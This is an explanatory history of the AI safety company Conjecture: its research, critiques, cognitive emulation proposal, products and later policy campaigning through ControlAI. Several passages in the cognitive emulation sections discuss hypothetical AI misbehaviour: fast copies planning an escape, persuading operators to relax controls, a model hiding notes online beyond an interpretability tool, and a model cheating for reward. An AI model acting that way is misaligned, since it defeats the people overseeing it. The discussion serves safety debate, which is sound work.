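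To pay for this, the leaders wanted to raise more venture capital. Lemma Labs, the company's separate product brand, would quickly build many demos and test them with outside users to see which became popular. It would use the company's existing infrastructure, and the leaders said it would not take resources from research. Money was tight, but the company was still growing and had at least nine jobs open until mid-December.

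Finally, Conjecture's leaders had become more optimistic about coordination, meaning attempts to get people working on AI to act together. In March they had doubted it could achieve much. Since then they had found other alignment labs keen to cooperate and alignment researchers willing to change their minds. They had also met many machine-learning experts who had never heard a strong technical argument for worrying about alignment. They hoped public debates would lead researchers to change their agendas, and on 11 December Gabriel Alfour held one with Christiano on Slack.

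### First responses

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, praised Conjecture for distinguishing between shipping things it liked and making progress on alignment. He found janus's posts and the infohazard policy thoughtful, although he disagreed with parts of them. He had thought there was an 87% chance that the company would be less competent at alignment than it turned out to be.

Pace worried that the products might be "the beginning of the end". He argued that a company might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and would hardly focus on alignment during that time. A successful AI product would also show other companies how much money there was to make. He suggested that Conjecture find a small market it could have to itself and not advertise its use of machine learning. He admitted that he wasn't sure what he would do in Conjecture's place if rich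 donors wouldn't pay.

He also thought Conjecture's coordination efforts were misguided. From the little he had seen, the company wanted everyone to feel comfortable, and he feared people would stop telling AI developers they might be endangering civilisation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had no view on Conjecture's efforts in particular but disagreed with the principle because he thought frankness could destroy cooperation that would benefit everybody. He gave the example of an animal-welfare campaigner who works with chicken farmers and presumably doesn't tell them everything she thinks. Nanda agreed with the leaders that Conjecture had not yet reached the hard core of alignment, and he strongly supported publishing small results.

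Alex Flint, another commenter, asked how the company chose what to work on in its two-week research sprints. He thought that people who had made real progress on alignment had done so by thinking about the problem for a long time. This is a good objection to the new method, because two weeks is enough to train a small autoencoder and see whether it recovers known features, but probably not enough to rethink what kind of thing GPT is. A company that judges work by what it learns every fortnight will tend to favour the first kind of project, even if nobody decides to stop the second. The leaders could answer that they had already allowed months for one conceptual project and thought the result too small.

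### The anonymous critique of June 2023

On 12 June 2023 an anonymous group called Omega published a much more hostile assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the second in a series that began with one of Redwood Research. Omega had sent Conjecture a draft and included the company's reply.

Outside critics judged most of Conjecture's public research to be of low quality. They thought that all of it combined would not amount to a paper for a workshop, a side event at a machine-learning conference with lower standards than the main programme. They complained that posts left assumptions unstated, presented evidence selectively and did not say how confident the writers were. The company's leaders thought they had polished their work too much, whereas these critics found many of the posts hard to understand. Both complaints may be fair, since a writer can spend months on the prose without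 showing which claims have evidence behind them.

The critics found the simulator frame helpful overall, especially for newcomers, but said that most researchers in language-model alignment already thought along similar lines. They objected more to the essay's speculative claims, citing, for example, the idea that a model playing a superintelligent AI would simply be superintelligent. A LessWrong reader replied that the essay doesn't claim this. The reader seems to be right, because under janus's prediction orthogonality thesis a character can be no more capable than the model itself.

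Others disagreed about which of Conjecture's work was good. One commenter, who knew some of the founders from EleutherAI, said only a few posts, including the one on polytopes, had met his expectations. He thought the core of the simulator idea dated from mid-2021 at the latest, and that another year of work had not made it technically good enough. Another commenter called the simulator idea the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022.

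The best defence came from a researcher who had never worked at Conjecture. He described its strategy as hits-based, meaning that it tried many things and expected most to fail and a few to matter a great deal. Under such a strategy, early output is a poor guide to success. The company's response to failure is a better one, and he thought it had responded well. He also knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of the posts on weight matrices and sparse coding, which he said had taken about three people two weeks.

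Rohin Shah answered that anyone can claim to be pursuing hits, so funders need some reason to expect one from a particular team. The critics added that the cost of the misses also counts. They are right about this, but they underrated the work on sparse autoencoders, which other groups had taken up by the end of that year.

The critics estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products. The first product, a transcription service called Verbalize, had come out early in 2023. The critics doubted that the company could make money without speeding up AI development, because a competitor with a stronger model could copy any successful product. Conjecture would then have to train frontier models itself or pay a rival for access to them, and either choice would intensify the race it wanted to slow.

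The critics were also concerned about who controlled Conjecture's decisions. They said the founders held most of the voting shares, investors owned about a third of the company, and no independent board could overrule the founders. The infohazard policy had no legal force, so Leahy or a majority of the owners could drop it, and only Leahy could see every project. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* recommends giving voting control to an independent board once the company passes a certain value. A defender replied that having an infohazard policy put Conjecture ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's charter had not prevented it from becoming a for-profit business.

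The critics' most serious charge, based on sources they would not name, was that Leahy told investors the company was mainly about products and told alignment funders it was mainly about safety. The researcher who had defended the company's strategy asked current and former staff, who said Leahy had been open with investors about wanting to reduce the risks from AI. Nobody outside Leahy's conversations with investors and funders can tell which account is accurate.

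### The reply and the corrections

Conjecture's executives called the critics' post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so in public. They complained that the critics had concentrated on old strategies, said nothing good about Leahy and relied on private conversations in a way that made a proper answer impossible. They believed most of the material came from the confidential discussions with the Future Fund and its regrantors. The critics denied this and said over 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions.

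Conjecture's executives also thought the attacks on their reputation stemmed from a disagreement about strategy. They had criticised effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and they wanted a ban on developing superintelligence. The critics replied that many effective altruists shared these concerns about the large laboratories, and that the concerns had not influenced their assessment of Conjecture.

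Before publishing, the critics made some changes in response to Conjecture's comments on the draft. They made the tone more neutral, clarified that Leahy had publicly admitted mistakes in his 2019 attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-2, and removed details of the company's growth plans. Over the four days after publication they revised the post again, adding passages about hits-based research and the team's lack of a track record. They also encouraged readers to ask other people about the charge of misrepresentation and draw their own conclusions. The largest change was to their advice for job-seekers. The copy of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on LessWrong still has the original heading, "We would advise against working at Conjecture". The revised version recommends most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture, but accepts that it might suit a few people who believe in cognitive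 emulation and can work with little mentoring.

Readers were divided over the post. At one point it had a score of 113 from 80 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum but 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong. Several readers objected to its anonymity, though the critics said this protected them from retaliation. *Against anonymous hit pieces*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts anonymity for whistleblowers but argues that people accused of bad character should normally be able to face their accusers.

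Commenters also gave conflicting accounts of working at the company. One had heard at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked there or considered it, and none of the stories were positive. This commenter said that Leahy had told the interpretability team to work on cognitive emulation instead, and that most of its members had left. A current employee replied that he enjoyed the job, and that all six colleagues he had asked did too. A former employee also recommended working there. These positive accounts are consistent with the reported departures, since the people who disliked the new direction had mostly gone.

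## Cognitive emulation: the proposal, the objections and what was built

Conjecture announced its new direction on 25 February 2023 in *Cognitive Emulation*, a short post that it described as a signpost. It proposed to build AI systems, called CoEms, whose abilities people could predict and limit. CoEms would not need to share human values, because the company thought that limiting a system was far simpler than aligning one. It hoped to build them before anyone deployed the first AGI. People could then use CoEms to speed up research on aligning systems much more capable than humans.

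Conjecture acknowledged similar ideas from Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, from Ought, a non-profit that builds tools for reasoning in small steps, and from John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and others. It said its own contribution was to take these ideas seriously and combine them.

### The five parts of the proposal

"Emulation" could already mean a simulation of a particular person's brain in this field, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em". Conjecture instead wanted to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, and either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out each one. A step only had to have the effects it would have in a person's thinking, with no unrecorded side effects, which the company called leaks. Conjecture compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which rules out certain memory errors by default. A programmer who needs to bypass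 the rules has to mark that code "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where to look.

Conjecture wanted systems that were "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Even a program that chose exactly the same moves as a grandmaster would fail this standard if it arrived at them in some other way. The company expected its approach to be slower than the usual one, and explained why by comparing two chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue needed a lot of custom work by people, while AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was far stronger and in some sense simpler.

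Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone understanding how, which covers most machine learning and a lot of human intuition. Developers usually make a model more capable by adding Magic, in the form of a larger network or more training. Conjecture wanted to use as little as possible, and to record where each piece was and why the system needed it. Users of a CoEm could then rely on their understanding of the system itself, whereas users of an em, which is as opaque as the brain it copies, would have to trust that the copy was accurate.

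Conjecture hoped this understanding would let developers predict what a system could do. Developers can't predict this for large networks, so they also don't know when one has become dangerous. Scaling laws forecast how much a model's loss will fall as developers add data and computing power, but not which abilities it will gain. People were still finding new uses for GPT-3, and new ways for it to fail, long after its release.

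The company planned to keep its systems within the range of human ability, because laws and organisations already work in that range and depend on limits to what any one person can do. Conjecture's reasoning was that society had long experience of how people go wrong, not that people were inherently safe. Its proposed test was to replace the people in any process with CoEms and see whether the process breaks or changes drastically. If it does, the developers have probably built something other than a CoEm.

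Finally, Conjecture expected CoEms to be retargetable, meaning that people could direct them to many different tasks. Humans are already retargetable to some extent. Speedrunners put enormous effort into finishing a video game a few seconds faster, and workers do many different things for pay. The company thought it could reproduce this flexibility while mostly leaving out emotions, values and desires.

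That last part fits badly with the replacement test. An accountant may refuse to falsify the books out of shame or fear of prison, and a company's controls depend partly on people like her. In a footnote, Conjecture listed emotional, cultural and self-preservational limits among those that human institutions take for granted. If it left these limits out of a CoEm, it would have to build in a substitute, which the proposal doesn't describe.

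In July the company gave a more practical account in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It would build libraries of "AI macros", reusable routines that each did a task at human level, and users would be able to read and edit the steps. Developers would use language models sparingly and train them for specific jobs. The company ruled out four common practices:

- scaling models up without limit
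- autonomous agents, alone or in swarms
- large opaque models where a more specific component would do
- training an entire system's behaviour by optimisation from end to end

Conjecture thought that this would leave misuse by people as the main risk, in place of misaligned AI.

### How this differed from the simulator view

Simulator research and cognitive emulation both draw on human thought. janus studied the characters a base model could produce, which didn't require knowing how the network produced them. Conjecture's leaders now wanted to design systems that reasoned as humans do, and they saw the network's opacity as the danger.

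A base model's imitation of Magnus Carlsen playing chess is a simulacrum but not a CoEm, because nobody knows how the network picks the moves, and a different prompt could make the same network do something entirely different. janus valued this range, but a developer who wants to know in advance what a system can do has good reason to avoid such a model. Asking it to imitate a sensible person doesn't help much, since the model may be far more capable than the person it imitates.

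"Cyborgism", published two weeks earlier, is closer to the new plan because both were attempts to get useful work from AI without building autonomous agents. But cyborgism relied on a person to choose among the outputs of an unpredictable base model, whereas the components of a CoEm were meant to be predictable.

Conjecture's stated reason for dropping the simulator work was lack of progress. In its main public accounts of the change, it never gave the danger of opaque models as a reason. In the November 2022 retrospective, it complained that the simulator work had taken months and helped experienced researchers little. In the February proposal, it criticised building large opaque models but didn't mention simulators. In their review of the company's first two years, published in February 2024, Leahy and colleagues listed simulators and cyborgism with interpretability and other approaches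 they had tried, and wrote that cognitive emulation came after "many months of dead ends".

The review also dates the first ideas behind cognitive emulation to the late summer of 2022, about when "Simulators" appeared. If this is right, Conjecture's leaders were already thinking about an alternative before the essay had attracted much criticism. But the company was describing its own past a year and a half later, when it was already committed to the new plan.

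### A plan without a method

The most common complaint was that nobody could tell what Conjecture was going to do. Garrett Baker, an early commenter, asked for one concrete research path. Another reader guessed that the plan meant a lot of mechanistic interpretability, with researchers explaining a language model part by part until little Magic remained. This reader liked the idea but doubted the field was ready for it. The one relevant result they had studied closely gave a clear match only for single-layer models doing linear regression. A less friendly commenter called the post a wish, arguing that if anyone knew how to make human-like systems without Magic, little of the alignment problem would remain.

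Conjecture had said in the post that it would share few technical details while other developers were racing to build powerful AI, and it had reviewed the text under its infohazard policy. The lack of detail was consistent with this, but readers could not tell whether Conjecture was keeping a method secret or did not have one.

On 9 March, Akash Wasil (posting as Orpheus16) and Nicholas Kees, who had written most of "Cyborgism", published *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, 2023), which they had drawn up with a colleague. They asked for an example of a CoEm experiment, examples of past systems that were both powerful and understandable, and the number of researchers assigned to the work. They thought reducing Magic was central to the proposal and wanted to know how Conjecture would do it. They accepted that some answers might be infohazards.

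Their best question was about predicting what a CoEm could learn to do. Neuroscientists who completely understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do today, but perhaps not what she will be able to do at thirty. Likewise, understanding a CoEm as it is now won't set a limit on what it can do later, if it can learn. Their colleague Charlotte added that people and computers can in principle carry out the same computations, so what matters is how long a task takes and how often it goes wrong. She thought predicting how those figures improve with practice would be about as hard for an understandable system as for any other.

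*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* also doubts that people are very retargetable. Payment changes what people do much more easily than what they want, and it is hard to imagine giving new goals to a neighbour as clever as you. The post allows that Conjecture may have meant only that CoEms would do the work they were given, but asks why retargetability would then be such an important property.

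Leahy thanked them and promised a post with answers within a couple of weeks. Another reader later asked whether he still planned to write it, and nobody replied in the thread. The July introduction described the intended design more fully but still reported no experiment.

### Whether human reasoning is a safe model

One reader, a moderate amateur chess player rated about 1400, doubted that anyone could write down the reasons people are good at chess. The player calculated only a few moves ahead, no deeper than as a beginner, and had heard that grandmasters don't go much deeper. The player attributed most of the skill to an intuition for promising moves, developed by playing and solving puzzles, that they couldn't explain. AlphaZero seemed to work similarly. If so, a program that was good at chess for human reasons would have a large opaque network at its centre.

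Conjecture had partly conceded this by counting human intuition as Magic and accepting that some Magic would remain. But it didn't say how much Magic was too much, and in some tasks nearly all of the skill may be something people can't explain.

Another reader pointed out that dividing an AI into components does not make it understandable, and that developers would have to show that a particular design is. People are also poor models, because they are hard to interpret, easy to mislead and often unethical. A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied that software has advantages over a brain, since its developers can read every connection, edit the software, wipe its memory and run it through the same test thousands of times. This is also true of the neural networks that Conjecture considered dangerous, and someone with access to every number in GPT-3 still wouldn't know what the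 numbers mean.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, disputed the assumption about institutions. Conjecture had written that people had plenty of experience building systems that were broadly beneficial and safe. He replied that people didn't know how to do this, since even companies concerned about AI safety were racing each other, and that this ignorance was a major reason for the current trouble. A reader responded that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times. That is fair, but the improvement took generations, and Conjecture expected AGI soon.

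### Fast copies

Limiting what one system can do at a time doesn't limit what many fast copies can do together. Igor Ivanov, a commenter on the list of questions, asked whether an AI was still within the human range if it wrote no better than a person but produced long texts in seconds, at any hour. Suppose a thousand copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, without a break. In a day they would do 10,000 days of work, or about 27 years' worth. Ordinary limits on working hours and headcount would barely constrain such a system.

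One reader imagined a group of CoEms with the equivalent of thousands of years to plan an escape. The reader thought the group would still be less dangerous than other AI, because CoEms with roughly human values probably wouldn't want to wipe out humanity. But Conjecture planned to leave values out of CoEms as far as it could, so there was no reason to count on them having human values.

Nobody knows the limits of human ability, either. A commenter noted that people were bad at arithmetic until they had a good way of writing numbers, and then became surprisingly good at it. Some people are also very persuasive, so a CoEm limited to what any human could ever do might still persuade its operators to relax their controls.

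The July introduction dealt with part of this by ruling out swarms of agents and keeping a person involved. These are rules about how people use a CoEm, not consequences of its human-like reasoning, so a careless company could drop them. The proposal conceded this when it said that CoEms would not solve misuse.

Rivals might also copy the idea without the precautions. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, from April 2023, argues that news of a successful new design could lead others to reproduce it, even if nothing leaked. It also points out that if Conjecture had to keep the system locked away, outsiders would have to take its safety on trust, much as they do with existing models. It ends by asking whether the proposal was "just another horse entering the race". Conjecture's secrecy partly addressed the risk of copying, but it made outsiders more reliant on trust.

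### Keeping up with end-to-end training

Many readers thought the plan would be too slow. One was reminded of AI before deep learning, when researchers tried to program intelligence piece by piece and got much worse results. The same reader expected only a short gap between AI that could help greatly with alignment and AI that was very dangerous, and thought an ordinary system would probably reach the useful stage first, with its successors becoming dangerous before CoEms caught up. Another reader would have liked the project better if it had started seven years earlier.

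Someone replied with the example of the human genome. A competitor using a different technology started sequencing it almost seven years after the original project and finished at about the same time. But the competitor's method was faster, and Conjecture called its own method slower.

Alfour had raised the same difficulty himself in his Slack discussion with Christiano, eleven weeks before the proposal. Conjecture published a summary and transcript in February 2024. Alfour expected people who simply trained large models to have a head start over those who were careful about the models' internals. He also expected AI companies to spend only about 1–5% of their investment on alignment, whereas Christiano predicted 5–50%. Christiano thought that in the bad outcomes he considered typical, concern about the risks would delay AI by one or two years. Even that delay would give a small company little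 time to develop a different way of building AI.

Much of their disagreement was about feedback. Alfour thought people were bad at breaking down large, abstract ideas such as "intelligence" or "corrigibility" (willingness to accept correction) without many measurements to guide them. Christiano thought researchers could get those measurements from weaker models, for example by studying one that cheats to get a higher reward and checking whether a remedy works. Researchers who relied on understanding a model's internals could try this on models that weren't yet dangerous.

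Alfour doubted that such results would hold in the real world. A model might start keeping notes on the internet, where an interpretability tool that examines only its weights would miss them. Christiano asked why researchers couldn't study that change in advance too. Alfour replied that the change need not coincide with catastrophe, but that it might come too late for researchers to study it adequately.

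If Christiano is right, developers can learn to make ordinary networks safe step by step, and there is much less reason to accept the delays of cognitive emulation. Alfour's view, if correct, strengthens the case for building differently, but it also strengthens one of the objections to his own plan. Researchers have to break human thinking into parts to build a CoEm, and he said people do that kind of work badly.

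The two men agreed that a network that can use even pencil and paper may reason in ways it can't alone. The combination could deliberately set out to take power from humanity even though nothing inside the network represented that aim. Neither man applied this to cognitive emulation in the published summary, but it also matters for CoEms because they combine models, programs and people. Developers would have to understand what the parts of a CoEm do together as well as what each does alone.

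Wasil and Kees asked whether the plan would work only if governments stopped others from using Magic. The proposal didn't settle this. By December 2024 the company was clearer, writing that its technical plan assumed people would choose not to go straight for superintelligence and so depended on political success.

### Parts that others could use

One commenter's expectations of Conjecture fell sharply after the announcement. The commenter argued that a small organisation is most useful when it produces components that others can add to their own work, as Conjecture had done with interpretability and simulators. In this reader's view, cognitive emulation had no connection to what anyone else was building, so it would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another reader defended the choice, arguing that such high-risk projects are neglected and produce most great advances.

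The history of sparse autoencoders supports the first commenter. Other researchers could use the method without adopting anything else from Conjecture, and even people who disagreed with "Simulators" could use its vocabulary. The February proposal gave researchers a goal and a test, but no tool or result.

### Products and the two-year review

Conjecture's first product after the retrospective was Verbalize, a transcription service from early 2023 that had no obvious connection with cognitive emulation. On its website, Conjecture later offered selected businesses custom systems and API access to its models. It also offered to automate their workflows "using Cognitive Emulation", with a chance to review every step.

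By February 2024 the company had about twenty employees. Leahy and colleagues described it as "all in on CoEm" and said it was already working with its first enterprise customers. They divided a job into simple building blocks and used a combination of language models and ordinary software to carry out each one. They also used fine-tuning, artificial training data and scaffolding, which is code that controls when to call a model and what to do with its output.

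They claimed that these systems performed the building blocks "with perfect accuracy". A CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time. If it could do a task once, it could repeat it any number of times.

Reliability is important in such a design because small chances of failure build up, as in Conjecture's calculation about keeping secrets. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing a whole job are:

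| Success rate per step | Ten steps | One hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Test runs alone can't prove that a system is perfectly accurate, though. Even 3,000 attempts without a mistake would give only about 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a thousand. The review doesn't name the tasks or give the number of attempts or the error rate.

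A system can also be reliable without being bounded. It may complete every task its developers tried and still be able to do dangerous things they never thought to try. Conjecture had made this complaint about GPT-3.

The claim made more sense as a commercial pitch. Businesses want software that follows instructions, not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder", as Leahy and colleagues put it. In 2022 Conjecture had planned to fund open-ended research with unrelated products, and its simulator work had offered customers nothing comparable. With cognitive emulation, the company could sell what it was researching, so it had a financial reason to prefer the idea even before it had evidence that it worked.

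### The roadmap for cognitive software

On 2 December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) presented a broader plan. It defined cognitive software, roughly, as anything an intern could be expected to do reasonably well from instructions on a sheet of paper, but that ordinary code couldn't yet do.

Leahy and Alfour compared current AI to a tangled database program. Someone who had worked on the program wrote online that programmers had to run millions of tests after every change, because nobody understood how the parts interacted. They thought AI was in a worse state, since a neural network has no readable code. Engineers can test one part of an ordinary program on its own, but an AI benchmark measures the behaviour of the entire model. Developers who improve one score may lower another without knowing why.

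The plan also appeared on LessWrong, as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. It had five phases, although the company was working on several at once:

| Phase | Aim | Position in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make small AI programs easy to write and run | An online platform, Tactics, open to test users |
| 2. Language | Design a programming language around calls to AI models | An early version, CTAC, which the company called a proof of concept |
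| 3. Horizontal scaling | Combine many simple programs without losing track of them | Some debugging tools in use at the company |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach models harder skills and know what they have learned | Internal research on fine-tuning |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that follow human reasoning | Some work done, with the explanation left for later |

Tactics handled databases, logins and connections to language models, so that a user could put an AI program online with a single line of code. Conjecture said its researchers had lost more time to such practical matters than to a shortage of ideas. Its example of using Tactics was a one-line request to a model for a random fluffy mammal.

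CTAC was partly a programming language and partly a way of writing prompts. Conjecture took inspiration from Ltac, a language that mathematicians use with the proof-checking program Coq. In Ltac, a user can attempt a step, and if it fails, the program returns the whole proof to its earlier state, which is hard to arrange in most languages. Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI, such as "reflect", which would make a system comment on a record of what it had just done, and "reify", which would turn such a record into a reusable program. The company was still deciding what the language should contain.

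For the third phase, Conjecture started from Voyager, an earlier system by other researchers in which GPT-4 learned to play the video game Minecraft by writing short programs for tasks such as making a chest. Later programs could call earlier ones. The system's new skills were code that a person could read, while GPT-4's network stayed the same. Conjecture wanted people to review such code before it ran, watch it running and inspect the record afterwards.

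Voyager is probably the most convincing illustration of the idea, and it also shows the difficulty. Some of its programs were sensible, but others were clumsy and overlapped, including one for catching exactly five fish safely. Conjecture hoped to control this with stricter programming rules and measures such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a program. A program with no branches scores 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. But the fluffy-mammal line also scores 1, although it calls an enormous neural network. Such measures cover only the readable code, not the Magic inside each call.

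The fourth phase was meant to deal with the model itself. The most ambitious idea was an "Empty Language Model", which would first learn general patterns without learning facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, check what the model had concluded from each, and undo any change that had unwanted effects. They would track both what information had gone in ("provenance") and what the model had generalised from it ("cognitive provenance"). For example, they might not want a coding model to learn human psychology from programmers' comments.

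It isn't clear that one can separate patterns from facts so neatly. A model that predicts "water" or "kettle" after "boil the" has learned something about kitchens. Conjecture said it couldn't afford to build an Empty Language Model and was working on fine-tuning instead. It called the research highly speculative, but also said it had made significant progress and thought it knew how to finish the work. It gave no results to support either claim.

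Cognitive emulation was now the final phase of the roadmap. The roadmap describes it mainly through examples, such as collecting the tricks that mathematicians teach each other by word of mouth and turning them into reusable programs. It defers the questions of how human cognition works and how to reproduce it.

One LessWrong reader thought Conjecture had lost its focus. The company had once concentrated on the chance that AI would kill everyone, but much of the new essay complained about AI-generated pictures, social media and coding assistants. This criticism was a little unfair, since the essay begins with the danger that AI would replace humanity, and its technical sections are about control. But it does spend a long time on poor-quality content before reaching those sections.

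### Evidence for a bounded system

Conjecture's own criteria suggest that it could have tested a CoEm by publishing a list of everything the system could do and letting outsiders look for abilities missing from the list. It could also have replaced the staff in an office process with the system and measured what changed, or shown how much of the system's work depended on Magic.

Neither Conjecture nor anyone independent appears to have published such a test. In Conjecture's list of publications up to February 2024, the proposal is the only technical item about cognitive emulation, and it contains no system or benchmark. The company's only later technical research on the list, from May 2023, is about finding the roles of components in existing neural networks. The December 2024 roadmap has no measurements either.

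The most concrete public examples were small. That December, Conjecture posted tutorials on using Tactics to make a text-based game and a copy of Infinite Craft, a web game in which players combine things to make new ones. The tutorials showed that people could build simple AI applications with the platform, but not that anyone could predict or limit what the underlying language models could do. Enterprise customers may have seen more impressive systems, and the company's secrecy rules could have kept some results private.

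## Policy advocacy and the end of the company

In early 2022, Conjecture's founders doubted that efforts to coordinate people working on AI could achieve much. Within three years its leaders were arguing for worldwide limits on AI development, and in 2026 Leahy left to join a campaign group.

### From questions to a pause

Conjecture's *AGI in sight* (2023) came out on 18 February, a week before the cognitive emulation proposal. In it, the company wrote that AGI had a significant chance of arriving in less than five years, and that it could think of no remaining obstacle that would take more than six months to overcome once people worked on it. Conjecture invited readers who disagreed to say so, but asked them not to name the obstacles, presumably so that nobody would remove them. This made the claim hard to test, because those obstacles would have been the best evidence against it.

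Conjecture also thought that nobody knew how to make language models truthful, and it did not expect anyone to solve alignment soon. It was more hopeful about solving narrower problems, such as limiting what a system can do.

Conjecture compared the race between AI companies to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves first loses, but both die if neither swerves. It knew of no regulation to slow the race and no major laboratory that had publicly shown interest in slowing down. But it did not propose a law, and only advised readers to ask people at AI companies whether they wanted to race and what their alignment plan was, then pass the answers on.

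In March, Leahy signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The major laboratories carried on. In May, he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it, but their agreement about the danger did not slow their companies' work. This may help explain why Conjecture's leaders turned from persuading developers to lobbying governments.

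Leahy was also losing confidence in some of the technical work. In a talk at MIT that March, he argued that mechanistic interpretability, one of Conjecture's original research directions, faced serious barriers to making AGI safe and would probably do more harm than good by default.

That October, he and Alfour criticised people who privately wanted progress towards AGI to stop but argued in public only for what they thought was feasible. If everyone does this, each person sees little support for stopping and concludes that it is impossible.

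### A single AGI laboratory and a limit on training

In the same month, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Miotti had led Conjecture's policy work. Under the proposal, governments would jointly run one highly secure institution and prohibit advanced AI development everywhere else. The institution would put safety first and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks.

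The exclusivity rule was meant to resolve the game of chicken. A laboratory that stops on its own may let a competitor take the lead, but under MAGIC the competitor would have to stop too. The rule would also give whoever controlled the consortium enormous power. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not try to show that governments would agree to it, and they left the details of enforcement to others.

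Any such ban needs a way to tell advanced AI from the rest. In November 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil, who had questioned the cognitive emulation proposal earlier that year, drafted a treaty that would prohibit anyone from training a system with more than an agreed amount of computation. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Under an illustrative cap of 10²⁴ operations, developers could not train that model, but they could train one half its size on the same text. They could calculate the number of operations before they started, and an inspector could check it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without understanding the network. That is an advantage if, as Conjecture believed, nobody can predict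 a model's abilities.

But the computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its ability. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. After three years, developers could stay under the cap and train a model that would once have taken eight times as much computation as the cap allows. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or prevent the discoveries. Conjecture's infohazard policy was meant to keep such discoveries from spreading, but it covered only one company.

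### The two plans of 2024

Miotti wrote *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. None of Conjecture's founders was an author. The plan was to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, build international institutions that could govern AI, and only then develop much more powerful systems under human control. During the first stage, governments would license powerful models and prohibit three kinds of AI:

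- systems that improve other AI systems
- systems that can break out of the environment their developers put them in
- systems whose abilities developers cannot reliably limit in advance

The last prohibition would have required every developer to give its systems the predictable limits Conjecture had promised for cognitive emulation, but nobody had publicly shown how to do this for a powerful general system.

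*The Compendium*, from the same autumn, was more of an argument than a policy plan. Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Adam Shimi and Chris Scammell, Conjecture's chief operating officer, published it under their own names. They wanted to collect the arguments for their view of the AGI race and of what people had to do to avoid a catastrophe. Much of it is about the motives of those driving the race, from people who expect AGI to create a utopia to companies afraid of falling behind.

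### Conjecture and ControlAI

Miotti ran ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In October 2023, before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, Leahy worked with ControlAI to argue for a pause. He attended the summit but feared it would achieve little.

Accounts differ on whether Leahy co-founded ControlAI, but the evidence suggests he had a smaller role. TIME magazine called Miotti the founder (quoted in Ji, 2026, *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*), and Leahy was an adviser before he joined the staff in 2026. Conjecture and ControlAI shared people and arguments, but ControlAI asked for donations instead of relying on investors and products.

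Ji, whose newsletter is hostile to ControlAI, claimed that the organization's only publicly named funder had led an early investment round in Anthropic. Even if true, this does not show that Conjecture paid for ControlAI or that the funder chose ControlAI's policies.

### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in the autumn of 2024. It asked each of them to sign a public statement because other lawmakers could see the signature. According to ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), the aim was to build common knowledge, meaning that lawmakers would know about the risk and know that their colleagues did too. Leahy and Alfour had made a similar argument in October 2023.

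The figures for this campaign are ControlAI's own. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. If most of them had first attended one of the roughly 140 briefings, about seven in ten briefings led to a signature. That rate is high, but lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the number of signatories at 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 7% of the 650 members of the House of Commons had signed, which was far from a majority but a lot of support for a small organisation that relied almost entirely on cold outreach.

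The signatures are also weaker evidence of support for a ban than they may seem, because the statement does not call for a prohibition. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign it and still want companies to build such systems under strict rules. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) explains that the group moved on to the case for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue better.

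The campaign also spread beyond Britain. Miotti, writing as Andrea (2026) in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, said that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. He credited the group's work with prompting two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings at the Canadian Parliament. Leahy, Miotti and the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute testified in Canada.

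Anyone can verify that parliamentary debates and hearings took place, but ControlAI's influence on them is harder to establish because other groups were warning lawmakers about the same risks.

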